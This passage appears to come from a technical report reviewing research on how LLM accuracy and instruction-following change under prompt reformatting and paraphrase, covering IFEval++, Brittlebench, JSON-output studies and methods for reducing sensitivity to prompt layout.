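Two models might both get the content right on 90 percent of items and always keep the required form on the original prompt. After any change to the prompt's layout or wording, the first loses the form in 2 percent of replies and the second in 20 percent. With exact matching, their accuracy drops by 1.8 and 18 points on the formatting test. On the reworded prompts, they fail the output instruction 2 and 20 percent of the time. Both tests measure how often the model writes prose when it should write a label, so these results don't show that the second model's understanding depends on layout, or that such dependence predicts its failures on reworded instructions.

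The prediction would still be useful. A developer who needs one-word replies would be right to avoid the second model, and could use the formatting test to identify it. But the correlation can't support the explanation that the model's answers depend on surface form. The prediction also wouldn't hold for uses where prose is acceptable, because the second model would do as well there as the first.

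A single reply can make an item look sensitive to both reformatting and paraphrase, because researchers often compare the reformatted and paraphrased prompts with the same original. If the model answers the original in prose and the other two with a bare label, exact matching records a flip for each. A prompt that changes both layout and wording causes a similar problem if a study counts it as both a formatting edit and a paraphrase.

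### Scoring content and form separately

To separate these cases, a study needs two scores for every reply. The first records which answer the reply gives, if any, regardless of its form. A person or a judge with access to the correct answer can assign it. The second records only whether the reply has the required form, which a simple program can usually check, as in IFEval. Maiti and Chowdhury used this approach in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* and found that one rewording cut LLaMA-3-8B's rate of usable JSON from 95 to 15 percent, while its category labels mostly stayed the same.

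The form score has to match the instructions in the prompt. In one cybersecurity benchmark, the model is told to put a severity code on the last line, but the scoring program accepts the last code anywhere in the reply. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* reports that these two rules gave different results in 30.4 percent of the cases where at least one found a code. Reworded prompts need the same check. If a tester drops "reply with one word" from a paraphrase, the request has changed and a full sentence is no longer a failure.

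Some researchers instead exclude replies they can't score. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) used a judge with pattern matching as a backup and obtained valid scores for 99.9 percent of 102,048 replies, so excluding the rest made almost no difference. But if a rewording makes most replies impossible to score, exclusion leaves a small and probably unrepresentative sample. Exclusion also removes replies that an instruction-following test needs to count.

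Scoring content and form separately lets a researcher test whether changes in content under reformatting predict content errors under rewording. A positive result would fit the surface-form view or the skill view. The researcher can also test whether loss of form under reformatting predicts loss of form under rewording, which concerns how consistently a model follows output requirements. A link between changes in content under reformatting and loss of form under rewording would be better evidence of a weakness that extends beyond output habits. Exact matching combines all of these relationships into one correlation.

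Content and form may still affect each other. A model that ignores a one-word limit and explains its reasoning first may reach a better answer than it would have given in one word. A rewording that prompts this could lower the form score while raising the content score, and exact matching would show only the loss in form. It therefore helps to report content accuracy separately for replies that followed the required form and replies that did not.

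## How reliably models follow reworded instructions

When a program can check the form of a reply, researchers can test many wordings of one requirement without needing people or a judge model to mark the answers. Earlier work on wording mostly measured accuracy. For example, in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023), Sun, Shaib and Wallace found that instruction-tuned models were less accurate on valid phrasings that hadn't appeared in their training. Two newer studies check form. Dong, Zhang and colleagues tested 46 models on 25 types of requirement in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, and Maiti and Chowdhury tested eight models on one JSON format.

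### Ten versions of each IFEval prompt

Dong and colleagues had a language model write nine variants of each of IFEval's 541 prompts. The resulting benchmark, IFEval++, has 541 families of ten "cousin prompts", each made up of an original and three variants of every kind in the table. One of the originals asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well.

| Kind of variant | What changes | Example | What the program checks |
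|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Only the wording | A "blog-style article" that "should be at least 400 words long" | At least 400 words |
| Added requirement | The prompt asks for one more thing | Also use plain text, with a blank line between paragraphs | At least 400 words |
| Reconfiguration | A number or the task itself | Around 450 words | Around 450 words |

Of the three kinds of variant, only the rephrasings keep the original request. For requirements with no number to adjust, such as a reply in JSON, the language model kept the requirement and changed the task around it. It was told that the new task should typically be "more challenging than the original task", so a failure on such a variant may come from added difficulty.

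GPT-5-mini then checked the variants. Its prompt included the scoring program's code, so it could catch variants that the program would score wrongly. In a test on 3,000 variants with deliberate errors, it caught 2,997. A model's accidental errors may be harder to spot than errors it inserts on request. If even 1 percent of the variants were impossible to satisfy, about 9 percent of families would contain at least one, and no model could pass those families. GPT-5 passed all ten versions in 78.4 percent of families, so impossible variants can affect at most the remaining 21.6 percent.

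### What success on all ten versions measures

Dong and colleagues propose reliable@k, the share of families in which the model passes all k prompts. With k = 1, it is ordinary accuracy on the original prompts. They use IFEval's strict score for whole prompts.

Suppose a model passes 95 percent of the prompts in each of ten versions. With 100 families, 50 of its 1,000 replies fail, and reliable@10 depends on how those failures are distributed across the families.

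| Where the 50 failures fall | Families with a failure | reliable@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| On all ten versions of the same 5 families | 5 | 95 |
| On 20 families, 2.5 each on average | 20 | 80 |
| Independently of one another | about 40 | about 60 |
| On 50 different families | 50 | 50 |

The third row follows from 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. More generally, if p is the average success rate over all k versions and R is reliable@k, the average number of failures in an affected family is

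k(1 − p) / (1 − R).

With ten versions, a result of 10 means the model fails the affected families in every version, and a result of 1 means it fails each of them only once.

At 95 percent, the variants add no information beyond the original prompts, because the model can't do certain tasks in any version. At 60 percent, the failures look random. If every family also has the same risk of failure, no test of an item, whether it uses formatting or anything else, could predict which prompts the model will fail. A value in between means that some families are riskier than others, so a warning test could identify them. It doesn't show whether those families are risky because the requirement is hard or because the model is sensitive to its wording.

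Dong and colleagues break down six models' results by type of requirement, which makes it possible to count failures. The accuracies seem to cover all ten versions of each prompt. For example, 82.4 percent of 25 prompts isn't a whole number, but 82.4 percent of 250 is 206. The counts below are based on all ten versions.

| Requirement | Model | Families | Failed replies | Families with a failure | reliable@10 (%) | Expected if independent (%) |
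|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include a title in double angle brackets | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 | 7 | 1 | 97.3 | 83 |
| Use a letter a certain number of times | GPT-5 | 33 | 10 | 4 | 87.9 | 74 |
| Write everything in capitals | Llama 3.3 70B | 25 | 44 | 17 | 32.0 | 14 |
| Reply in JSON | GPT-4.1 | 17 | 8 | 8 | 52.9 | 62 |

Gemini's seven failures with titles were all in one family, so the model had trouble with one task but almost no trouble with the requirement in general. GPT-4.1 could produce JSON for every family, but in eight of the 17 it failed on one version of the prompt.

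The JSON result may depend as much on the variants as on the models. Each of the six models failed at least one version in six to eight of the 17 families, and GPT-5 (eight) did no better than Qwen3-32B (seven). An added requirement that is hard to combine with JSON could make both strong and weak models fail.

The requirement to write everything in capitals, from the kettle example, had the largest loss. On average, the six models met it in 79.7 percent of replies, but they met it in all ten versions for only 38.7 percent of families. For titles, the figures were 99.1 and 96.0 percent. A single average over all 25 requirements would not show this difference, and a test of rewording that used only titles would show almost no problem.

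### Losses and rankings across 46 models

Of the 46 models, 20 are proprietary, all from OpenAI or Google, and 26 are open. They range from a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and open models such as Qwen3-Next and Kimi K2. The conference version of the paper appeared in July 2026, but none of the models is newer than September 2025, so the results don't cover the current generation.

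Dong and colleagues report losses as a percentage of each model's accuracy on the original prompts. Qwen3-0.6B lost the most, 61.8 percent, and GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 54.7 percent. GPT-5, the most reliable model, lost 18.3 percent, as its accuracy fell from 95.9 to 78.4 percent. For four other models, they also ran each original prompt ten times with random sampling on and measured the share of prompts that the model followed every time.

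| Model | Accuracy on original prompts (%) | Same prompt passed ten times (%) | reliable@10 (%) | Expected if independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2 | 67.0 | 52.5 | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 | 27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 | 44 |
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | not given | 78.4 | 66 |

The last column gives the value expected if the model does as well on the variants as on the originals. If the variants are harder, the expected value would be even lower. Failures therefore cluster in certain families in all five models, and cluster strongly in the weaker ones.

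Changing the prompt hurt performance more than rerunning it did. The evidence for this is stronger than it appears in the table, because the reruns used random sampling, while the main test normally used the most probable next token. Random variation between runs should therefore account for little of Llama's fall from 92.1 to 71.0.

The relative loss also shrinks as accuracy rises, from 52 percent for Qwen2.5-7B to 18 percent for GPT-5, as the skill view predicts. These five models rank in the same order on ordinary accuracy and reliable@10. But the two measures rank some other models differently. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among the open models on accuracy and seventh on reliable@10, and Qwen3-14B was less accurate than Qwen3-32B but more reliable. Dong and colleagues conclude that reliability is a "second-order property" beyond accuracy.

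A rise of ten places is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because ranks exaggerate small differences. With 541 prompts, sampling error on an accuracy of about 85 percent is roughly three points either way, so models in a crowded part of the ranking can change places by chance. One large move is also little evidence of how well the two rankings agree overall. The exceptions show that accuracy is an imperfect guide to reliability, but not that it is a poor one.

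### Rewording without a change of task

Reliable@10 combines rewording with changed numbers, new tasks and extra requirements. Reliable@4 on the original prompt and its three rephrasings measures strict rewording. Most models handled these rephrasings well, and typically scored higher on them than on the other two kinds of variant. A loss of 18 or 62 percent therefore overstates how often rewording alone makes a model fail.

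A small change to a request can have a large effect. In a pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts with a word limit and varied the limit from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make the model fail on many prompts, even though the new limit is easier to meet. This is a weakness, but it isn't a failure on a paraphrase, because changing the limit changes what the instruction means.

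Rewording alone still lowers reliability. In families extended using only rephrasings, reliability kept falling until each family had about 16 prompts. Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1-mini were about equally reliable in small families, but GPT-4.1-mini was more reliable in larger ones. Three rephrasings may be too few to distinguish models that respond differently to wording.

If the surface-form view is right, models should fail more often on unfamiliar wording. Dong and colleagues tested this with perplexity, the measure of unfamiliarity that Haller and colleagues used. For each of two models, they took 1,200 prompts, half of which the model had followed, and checked whether perplexity separated successes from failures. It did little or no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.50 for Qwen3-8B and 0.53 for Qwen2.5-7B. A probe of the models' internal states before they replied reached 0.76 on both.

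This counts against familiarity as a general explanation, but the comparison pooled many requirements. Some requirements are harder than others however they are worded, and those differences could hide an effect of wording within a family. Comparing the perplexity of rephrasings of the same prompt would be a better test.

Many of the failures were on prompts the model could satisfy. When the researchers counted a prompt as passed if any of three replies was acceptable, Qwen3-4B scored above the 71.0 percent that Llama 3.3 70B reached with one reply per prompt. Developers can use this method only if a program can identify the acceptable reply, as it can for IFEval's requirements.

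### One JSON format in four wordings

Maiti and Chowdhury kept the task constant and changed only the prompt. Eight open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, sorted 4,000 news excerpts into four categories. Every reply had to be a JSON object with three fields: the category, a supporting quotation of five to ten words, and three short terms copied from the text. Each model answered a base prompt and three paraphrases of it, three times each, at a low temperature.

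The table shows how often a program could extract valid JSON from the reply. The last column gives the lowest and highest rates at which a paraphrase led to the same category as the base prompt, even if the JSON was broken.

| Model | Base (%) | Paraphrase 1 (%) | Paraphrase 2 (%) | Paraphrase 3 (%) | Same category as base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95 | 15 | 28 | 96 | 83–94 |
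| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 97 | 96 | 98 | 97 | 91–93 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99 | 31 | 98 | 31 | 94–95 |
| Falcon3 7B | 97 | 95 | 98 | 98 | 95–96 |
| Hermes 3 8B | 98 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 90–96 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 38 | 29 | 89 | 14 | 20–35 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 97 | 98 | 98 | 85 | 91–95 |
| LFM2 8B | 97 | 98 | 98 | 96 | 93–94 |

Maiti and Chowdhury conclude that robustness in carrying out an instruction is "not captured by accuracy alone", but they reported only whether the categories agreed, not accuracy. Their results still show that success with one wording is a poor guide to success with another. Seven models produced valid JSON at least 95 percent of the time with the base prompt, but that rate collapsed on some paraphrases for two of them, including Qwen2.5, which had the best base score. The collapse resembles the drift into prose that Liu and Meng found.

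Variation between runs can't explain the collapses. When the base prompt was run three times, Llama produced extractable JSON every time for 90 percent of excerpts, and Qwen2.5 was even more consistent. By contrast, Olmo gave the same category in all three runs for only 34 percent of excerpts, so its low agreement between wordings may not come from the paraphrases.

The paraphrases themselves may explain Qwen2.5's failures. The base prompt and paraphrase 2 specify that the three copied terms must be a list, while paraphrases 1 and 3 specify only that the field must contain three terms. Qwen2.5 fell to 31 percent only on those two wordings. In the example that Maiti and Chowdhury print for paraphrase 1, it wrote the terms one after another without the brackets that make them a list. This was still a failure, because the prompt asked for valid JSON, but the paraphrase had left out a detail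 that would have helped prevent it. Olmo also did worst on paraphrases 1 and 3.

Llama did well on paraphrase 3, which doesn't mention the list, and badly on paraphrase 2, which does, so the missing word doesn't explain its results. No wording was bad for every model, so a developer couldn't fix the problem by reusing one model's best prompt on another.

The prompts also required more than valid JSON. No model met all the rules for the three fields in more than 58 percent of replies under any wording. All four prompts forbade text outside the JSON object, but the models consistently broke that rule across wordings, in at least 84 percent of replies in every case. The paper's separate measure of agreement in following the rules is hard to use. It is supposed to count cases where both replies are valid, but for LFM2 it is 69 percent on a pair of prompts where one had only 9 percent valid replies.

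The paraphrases changed layout as well as wording. The base prompt has headings such as "Output Format" and "Constraints". Paraphrase 1 uses different headings, and paraphrase 3 moves the rule against extra text ahead of the field descriptions. Llama's collapse could therefore come from the new wording, the new layout or both. Maiti and Chowdhury had no version that changed only the layout, and IFEval++ has no formatting edits, so neither study measured formatting sensitivity in the models it tested on reworded prompts.

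## Whether fragile models and fragile items are the same under both tests

A study can show whether the same models are fragile in both ways only if it applies both kinds of edit to the same models and questions. Chatterjee and colleagues did this with small models from 2023 and 2024. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) covers newer models: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, three Llama models and three Qwen3 models. Its main results are for four groups of edits on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and GPQA.

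| Group | Edits |
|---|---|
| Word manipulation | Typing errors, dropped function words, split or merged words, extra spaces |
| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt |
| Augmentation | A persona for the model, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrase | New vocabulary, new grammar or a free rewording, all written by GPT-4o |

### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

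Accuracy on one set of prompts doesn't show whether a model's errors come from hard questions or from unlucky versions of easier ones. To separate the two, Romanou and colleagues marked every version of every item right or wrong and split the variance of those marks. If pᵢ is the share of versions of item i that the model gets right, and p̄ is its average accuracy, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

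Var(pᵢ) is large when the model gets some items right in nearly every version and others wrong in nearly every version. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is large when the model gets the same item right in some versions and wrong in others. The brittleness score is the share of total variance that comes from this second term, the prompt term.

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, had already used this split for paraphrases alone. They showed that the probability that a model gets the same mark on two paraphrases of a problem is 1 minus twice the prompt term. The table applies both measures to three invented models, each with 80 percent accuracy.

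| Pattern of results | Variance from items | Variance from prompts | Brittleness score (%) | Chance of the same mark on two versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 80% of items, always wrong on the rest | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Always right on 60% of items, right in half the versions of the rest | 0.06 | 0.10 | 63 | 80 |
| Right in 80% of the versions of every item | 0 | 0.16 | 100 | 68 |

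Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems. Some problems ask whether new information makes a claim more or less likely. For example, a bowler is less likely to have scored a strike if the ball first fell into the gutter. Consistency across paraphrases rose sharply with pretraining but not with fine-tuning, and no model combined high accuracy with high consistency.

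In *Brittlebench*, prompts accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude. They accounted for over half on MMLU and GPQA, but most of the variance on the other four benchmarks came from the items.

These shares include rerun noise, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once. A model with an even chance of getting an item right on each run will get about half the versions right even if the edits have no effect. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat the prompt share as an upper limit.

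The brittleness score also depends on how many versions of an item the model fails, regardless of which ones. An item the model fails under two kinds of padding counts the same as one it fails under one kind of padding and one paraphrase. A model can therefore score high whether its padding and paraphrase failures fall on the same items or on different ones.

### Padding and paraphrase across eight models

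The table gives a rough comparison of models under padding and paraphrase, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks without worked examples in the prompt. The drop is the accuracy lost under the most harmful edit in each group. The published ranges count the original prompt as one of the versions.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Padding: drop | Padding: range | Paraphrase: drop | Paraphrase: range |
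|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 1.87 | 3.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5 | 73.97 | 0.77 | 1.60 | 5.66 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53 | 5.41 | 5.41 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.50 | 16.47 | 16.51 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.71 | 7.17 | 7.60 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 6.65 | 6.98 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67 | 10.51 | 10.51 | −0.01 | 2.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 21.61 | 21.61 | 0.00 | 3.23 |

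Padding hurt performance more than paraphrasing did in every model except GPT-5. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports the opposite on three datasets, where paraphrases lowered scores more than superficial edits did. Neither result shows whether the same models are fragile under both kinds of change.

Romanou and colleagues don't report how sensitivity to padding relates to sensitivity to paraphrase. The rank correlations below were calculated for this report from their published figures.

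| Measure of sensitivity | All eight models | Without GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | −0.48 | −0.21 |
| Range | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Range over the edited versions only | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Range, leaving out padding with quotation marks | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The two Llama 3.1 models account for much of the difference between drop and range. Both lost a lot of accuracy under padding, but the paraphrases raised their accuracy, by 1.8 to 3.2 points for the 8B model and 1.9 to 2.4 for the 70B. They therefore rank as the least sensitive to paraphrase by drop, which counts gains as zero, but as the most sensitive after GPT-5 by range, which includes gains. The 70B model's accuracy varied by less than half a point across paraphrases, so most of its range comes from a similar gain over the original on every paraphrase.

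The drop is the more natural measure of failure, since a model that improves on reworded prompts hasn't failed on average. But a model can improve on average and still get some items wrong that it got right with the original wording. This gain also depended on the setup. When the prompt included worked examples, paraphrasing lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 3.3 to 4.3 points.

GPT-5 has so much influence because it was the least sensitive model to padding and the most sensitive to paraphrase. For the range, it contributes 49 of the 68 in the sum of squared differences between the models' two ranks. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. That is a reason to check the results without it, but not to discard it, because many evaluations use that setting. Its position is also uncertain. When they resampled the benchmarks, the 95 percent interval for its drop ran from 0 to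 10.9 points under padding and from 0.7 to 12.4 under paraphrase.

Eight models are too few to settle the matter anyway. The standard approximation converts a correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. A correlation of 0.5 among eight models therefore has a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.32 to 0.89. On its own, 0.79 among seven models would just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. But it is the highest of the eight figures above, and it depends on removing a model whose result was already known.

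Padding is also only a partial substitute for formatting changes. Extra spaces and line breaks are formatting edits, but quotation marks can carry meaning, and they hurt performance the most in seven of the eight models. Without them, Qwen3-8B drops from second most sensitive to third least sensitive. All of the padding is at the ends of the prompt, whereas Sclar and colleagues changed the separators and casing inside it.

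### What accuracy and scoring explain

Differences in accuracy partly explain even the highest correlation. Among the seven models other than GPT-5, less accurate models had wider ranges under both padding (a rank correlation of 0.71) and paraphrase (0.93). Controlling for accuracy lowers the correlation between the two ranges from 0.79 to 0.47, with an interval of roughly −0.55 to 0.93.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-8B both scored about 78.5 percent on the original prompts, but padding lowered Claude's accuracy by 1.9 points and Qwen's by 16.5. As with the gpt-oss models, a robustness test revealed a difference that the accuracy scores did not. The difference didn't carry over to rewording, which lowered accuracy by 0.4 points for Claude and 0.6 for Qwen. A developer who chose Claude over Qwen because of the padding test would have gained almost no accuracy on reworded questions.

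Sensitivity to padding did not even carry over well from one type of task to another. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-32B lost 5.4 points under padding and Llama 3.3 70B lost 6.7. On GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution, Qwen lost 44.6 points and Llama lost 4.5.

Some of the losses on multiple-choice questions probably come from scoring. The models had to put their chosen letter inside an answer tag, and the scoring program read only that tag. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7 percent when the prompt included worked examples and was enclosed in quotation marks. Guessing would give 20 to 25 percent on most of these questions, so many of its replies probably had no usable tag. Paraphrase never pushed a model's average below the level of guessing. The losses from padding and paraphrase should correlate only weakly if padding mainly disrupts the form of the reply and paraphrase mainly affects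 the choice of answer.

### A stronger correlation on business tasks

The scores published by Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, give a much higher correlation. They tested 11 models on four business tasks, such as summarising support chats and answering questions from documents. For most tasks, GPT-4.1 compared a model's replies to the original and altered prompts, and if the content differed, it graded the quality of both. The robustness score is

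1 − (share of pairs whose content changed × share of those whose quality also changed).

For GPT-5.2, the content changed in 14.3 percent of pairs and the quality changed in 63.1 percent of those, which gives a score of about 91 percent. A change in quality counts whether the reply got better or worse.

The "general" edits include changes to spacing, punctuation, casing, spelling and tone, as well as paraphrases. The "format" edits ask for the reply in JSON, YAML or a similar format instead of free text. Across the 11 models, the rank correlation between the two scores, also calculated for this report, is 0.95, with an interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.99.

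Unlike Romanou and colleagues, Bogavelli and colleagues measured rerun noise by giving each model the same prompt twice. The average score was 94.3 percent, so quality changed in almost 6 percent of pairs without any edit. This noise accounts for 6.7 of the 9.3 points GPT-5.2 lost under general edits. Subtracting each model's noise lowers the correlation between general and format scores only slightly, to 0.90.

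Even so, this agreement is weak evidence that formatting sensitivity predicts failure on reworded instructions. The general score combines formatting edits with paraphrases, and a request for JSON changes what the user asks for. The general score also has a rank correlation of 0.95 with the score on prompts translated into other languages, so the agreement isn't specific to formatting.

The same models did well under almost every change. This could reflect a shared factor, a single trait that makes scores on several robustness tests rise and fall together. It could also reflect differences in skill, or a judge that detects changes more readily in some models' replies than in others'. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because Ministral 3 8B came third overall and Llama 3.1 8B came last. The comparison doesn't control for how well each model did the tasks to begin with, so it can't separate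 robustness from skill.

### Rankings under altered prompts

Romanou and colleagues also report that a single edit changed the order of the six open models in 63 percent of cases. This includes very small changes, such as a swap between two neighbouring models, which only lowers the rank correlation with the original order to 0.94. Padding disturbed the order most, with an average correlation of 0.63 for line breaks and 0.67 for quotation marks, compared with 0.84 to 0.89 for the three kinds of paraphrase.

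Lunardi and colleagues tested 34 models on paraphrased questions and found that scores fell but rankings stayed relatively stable. The models' average accuracy ranged from 24 to 87 percent, so most pairs were too far apart for a loss of a few points to reverse their order. Kostić and colleagues, by contrast, report that both synonyms and grammatical changes disrupted the rankings on complex tasks.

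Rankings can also stay stable when models differ greatly in fragility. Suppose model A scores 85 percent and model B scores 70, and rewording lowers A's score by eight points and B's by one. A still leads, by 77 to 69, although it is far more sensitive to rewording. Lunardi and colleagues' result therefore suggests that the original wording is usually good enough for ranking models by accuracy. It doesn't show whether a formatting test would identify the models that lose the most accuracy, and they did not apply any formatting edits.

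### Whether the same items are affected

Even a strong correlation across models wouldn't show that a formatting test can flag individual requests. The nearest evidence on individual items comes from *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026). They added irrelevant text before each question and left the question itself unchanged. In the main test, the added text was about 10,000 tokens of words made from random letters. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks.

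To distinguish the effect of the added text from rerun noise, they ran each question 20 times without it and 20 times with it, and did this twice for each of ten texts. They then resampled the runs without added text to estimate how much change would appear by chance, and subtracted that amount.

Most of the effect did not show up in average accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-4.1's average accuracy stayed at 78.0 percent, but its chance of answering a given question correctly rose or fell by an average of 4.3 points after correction for noise. That chance fell by an average of 19.7 points on the tenth of questions with the largest drops, and gains on other questions offset these drops.

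The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. For each pair of models, Zhang and colleagues also compared the tenth of questions on which each model lost the most. Of all the questions in either group, about 9 percent were in both, compared with 5 percent expected by chance. A developer therefore can't assume that questions that are fragile for one model will be fragile for another. Ambiguous questions were no more likely to be affected than clear ones.

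The overlap was greater within a single model. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 four kinds of irrelevant text: invented words, random tokens, web pages, and earlier questions with the model's answers. The average correlation between changes under any two kinds was 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA, so a question affected by one kind of text was somewhat more likely to be affected by another.

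Part of this correlation may be an artefact. If Zhang and colleagues compared all four kinds of text with the same 20 runs of the bare question, a high score on those runs by chance would make GPT-5.4 appear to get worse with every kind of text. Random variation in the other runs would weaken the correlation.

The amount of text also changed which questions were affected. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens of invented words correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only at 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 0.54 and 0.24. Shared baseline runs would have raised these correlations, so they can't explain the drop. If more of the same meaningless text affects largely different questions, there is little reason to assume that a formatting edit and a paraphrase affect the same ones.

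The skill view predicts that any edit will most affect the questions on which a model is unsure. In Zhang and colleagues' data, uncertainty without the added text correlated at 0.66 with the size of the change. But an unsure model's results also vary more by chance, which affects both measures when they come from the same runs. When the measures came from separate runs, the correlation was 0.21. Uncertainty did not predict whether the model would do better or worse. It helps explain which items change, but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

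These correlations are only a rough guide to how much the two failures overlap, because added text is neither a formatting edit nor a paraphrase. *Brittlebench* provides some indirect evidence. Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of edits to Qwen3-8B on MMLU. If two edits caused errors on exactly the same items, using both should do little more harm than using the worse one alone. Most pairs did more harm than either edit alone, with losses of up to about 45 percent. The edits may affect different items, but combining them could also cause errors on items that the model answered correctly under each edit separately.

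None of these studies reports whether the items that flip under a formatting edit are the ones that flip under a paraphrase. Romanou and colleagues have most of the data for a first check, since they scored every item under both padding and paraphrase. But they ran each version only once, so they couldn't tell how much of any mismatch was due to variation between runs.

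## Whether training against one failure reduces the other

Comparisons between models can't easily show that formatting sensitivity and failure on reworded instructions share a cause, because models differ in size, training data and skill. A training experiment avoids much of this problem by fine-tuning one copy of a model on questions in a single layout and another copy on the same questions in many layouts, then testing both on new layouts and on paraphrases. If the second copy answers paraphrases more consistently, although its training never varied the wording, the two failures probably share a cause. If it is more consistent only across new layouts, they probably have separate causes.

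Such a result could still be misleading. Fine-tuning usually raises accuracy, and more accurate models tend to be more consistent. Fine-tuning also teaches a model to reply in the expected form, which removes apparent changes in its answers when the scorer is strict. If the training doesn't reduce sensitivity to layout, there is no improvement to transfer to reworded instructions.

### Five methods for reducing sensitivity to layout

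In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared five methods on eight open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. They used 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks and built layouts from the same kinds of elements that Sclar and colleagues used. The baseline prompt had two worked examples in the same layout as the question. They measured the range over ten layouts.

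| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Subtracts each answer's average log probability over a batch of questions | Range fell on six of eight models, and accuracy rose on all eight |
| Template ensembles | Averages the answer probabilities over five layouts | Range fell on four models, but accuracy also fell |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | Penalises answers whose probability varies when random tokens replace 15 percent of the prompt | Ranked below the baseline for classification quality |
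| Fine-tuning on varied layouts | Trains a small set of added parameters (a technique called LoRA) on questions in many layouts | Range fell on one model and rose on another, while accuracy rose the most |
| Fine-tuning with a consistency penalty | Also penalises differences between the model's output probabilities under two layouts | Lower accuracy and a wider range than fine-tuning without the penalty |

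Only the two fine-tuning methods change the model. Fine-tuning on varied layouts used up to 1,000 questions from each of the test tasks and raised accuracy well above the baseline, but it didn't make most models steadier. This result fits poorly with the skill view, which predicts that consistency rises with accuracy. But the baseline's worked examples may already have made answers steadier. The study also didn't fine-tune any model on a single layout, so it can't separate the effect of varied layouts from that of fine-tuning in general.

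Batch calibration is more informative about the cause. Suppose a new layout adds 0.5 to the log probability of "positive" on every review. The average for "positive" also rises by 0.5, so subtracting it cancels the change exactly. If the layout affects some reviews more than others, the differences remain. The method's success suggests that part of the sensitivity to layout is a general bias towards certain answers. Subtracting the average would also cancel a general bias caused by a paraphrase, but Seleznyov and colleagues didn't test rewordings. Subtraction would not cancel effects specific to one item, which Sadrieh found to be about half of the variability between phrasings.

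Calibration works less well when one answer is much more common than the others, because it pushes a model towards using all answers equally. When 90 percent of a task's questions had the same answer, calibration's average rank among five approaches, including the baseline, worsened from 2.6 to 3.2. Fine-tuning on about 50,000 examples from another collection left accuracy below the baseline, so the earlier gains depended on training with the same tasks used for testing. New combinations of familiar layout elements made little difference to the fine-tuned models, but fine-tuning had given them little robustness to lose.

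Sensitivity to layout also depended on how the answer was read. On all eight models, accuracy varied more between layouts when a program extracted the answer from the generated text than when it picked the option the model rated most probable. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation was about 16 points with generated text and 1.5 points with option probabilities. Hua and colleagues had found large swings with option probabilities, but their templates also changed the requested form of the reply. For long mathematical solutions, Seleznyov and colleagues found that which method of choosing tokens gave steadier results depended on the model.

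They also tested two larger models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, on ten of the tasks. For these models, they adapted the ensemble method by taking a majority vote over answers from several layouts.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Range (points) | Accuracy with voting (%) | Range with voting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 16.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.5 | 19.0 | not tested | not tested |
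| GPT-4.1 | 62.4 | 3.2 | 62.5 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1 | 4.5 | 74.2 | 2.8 |

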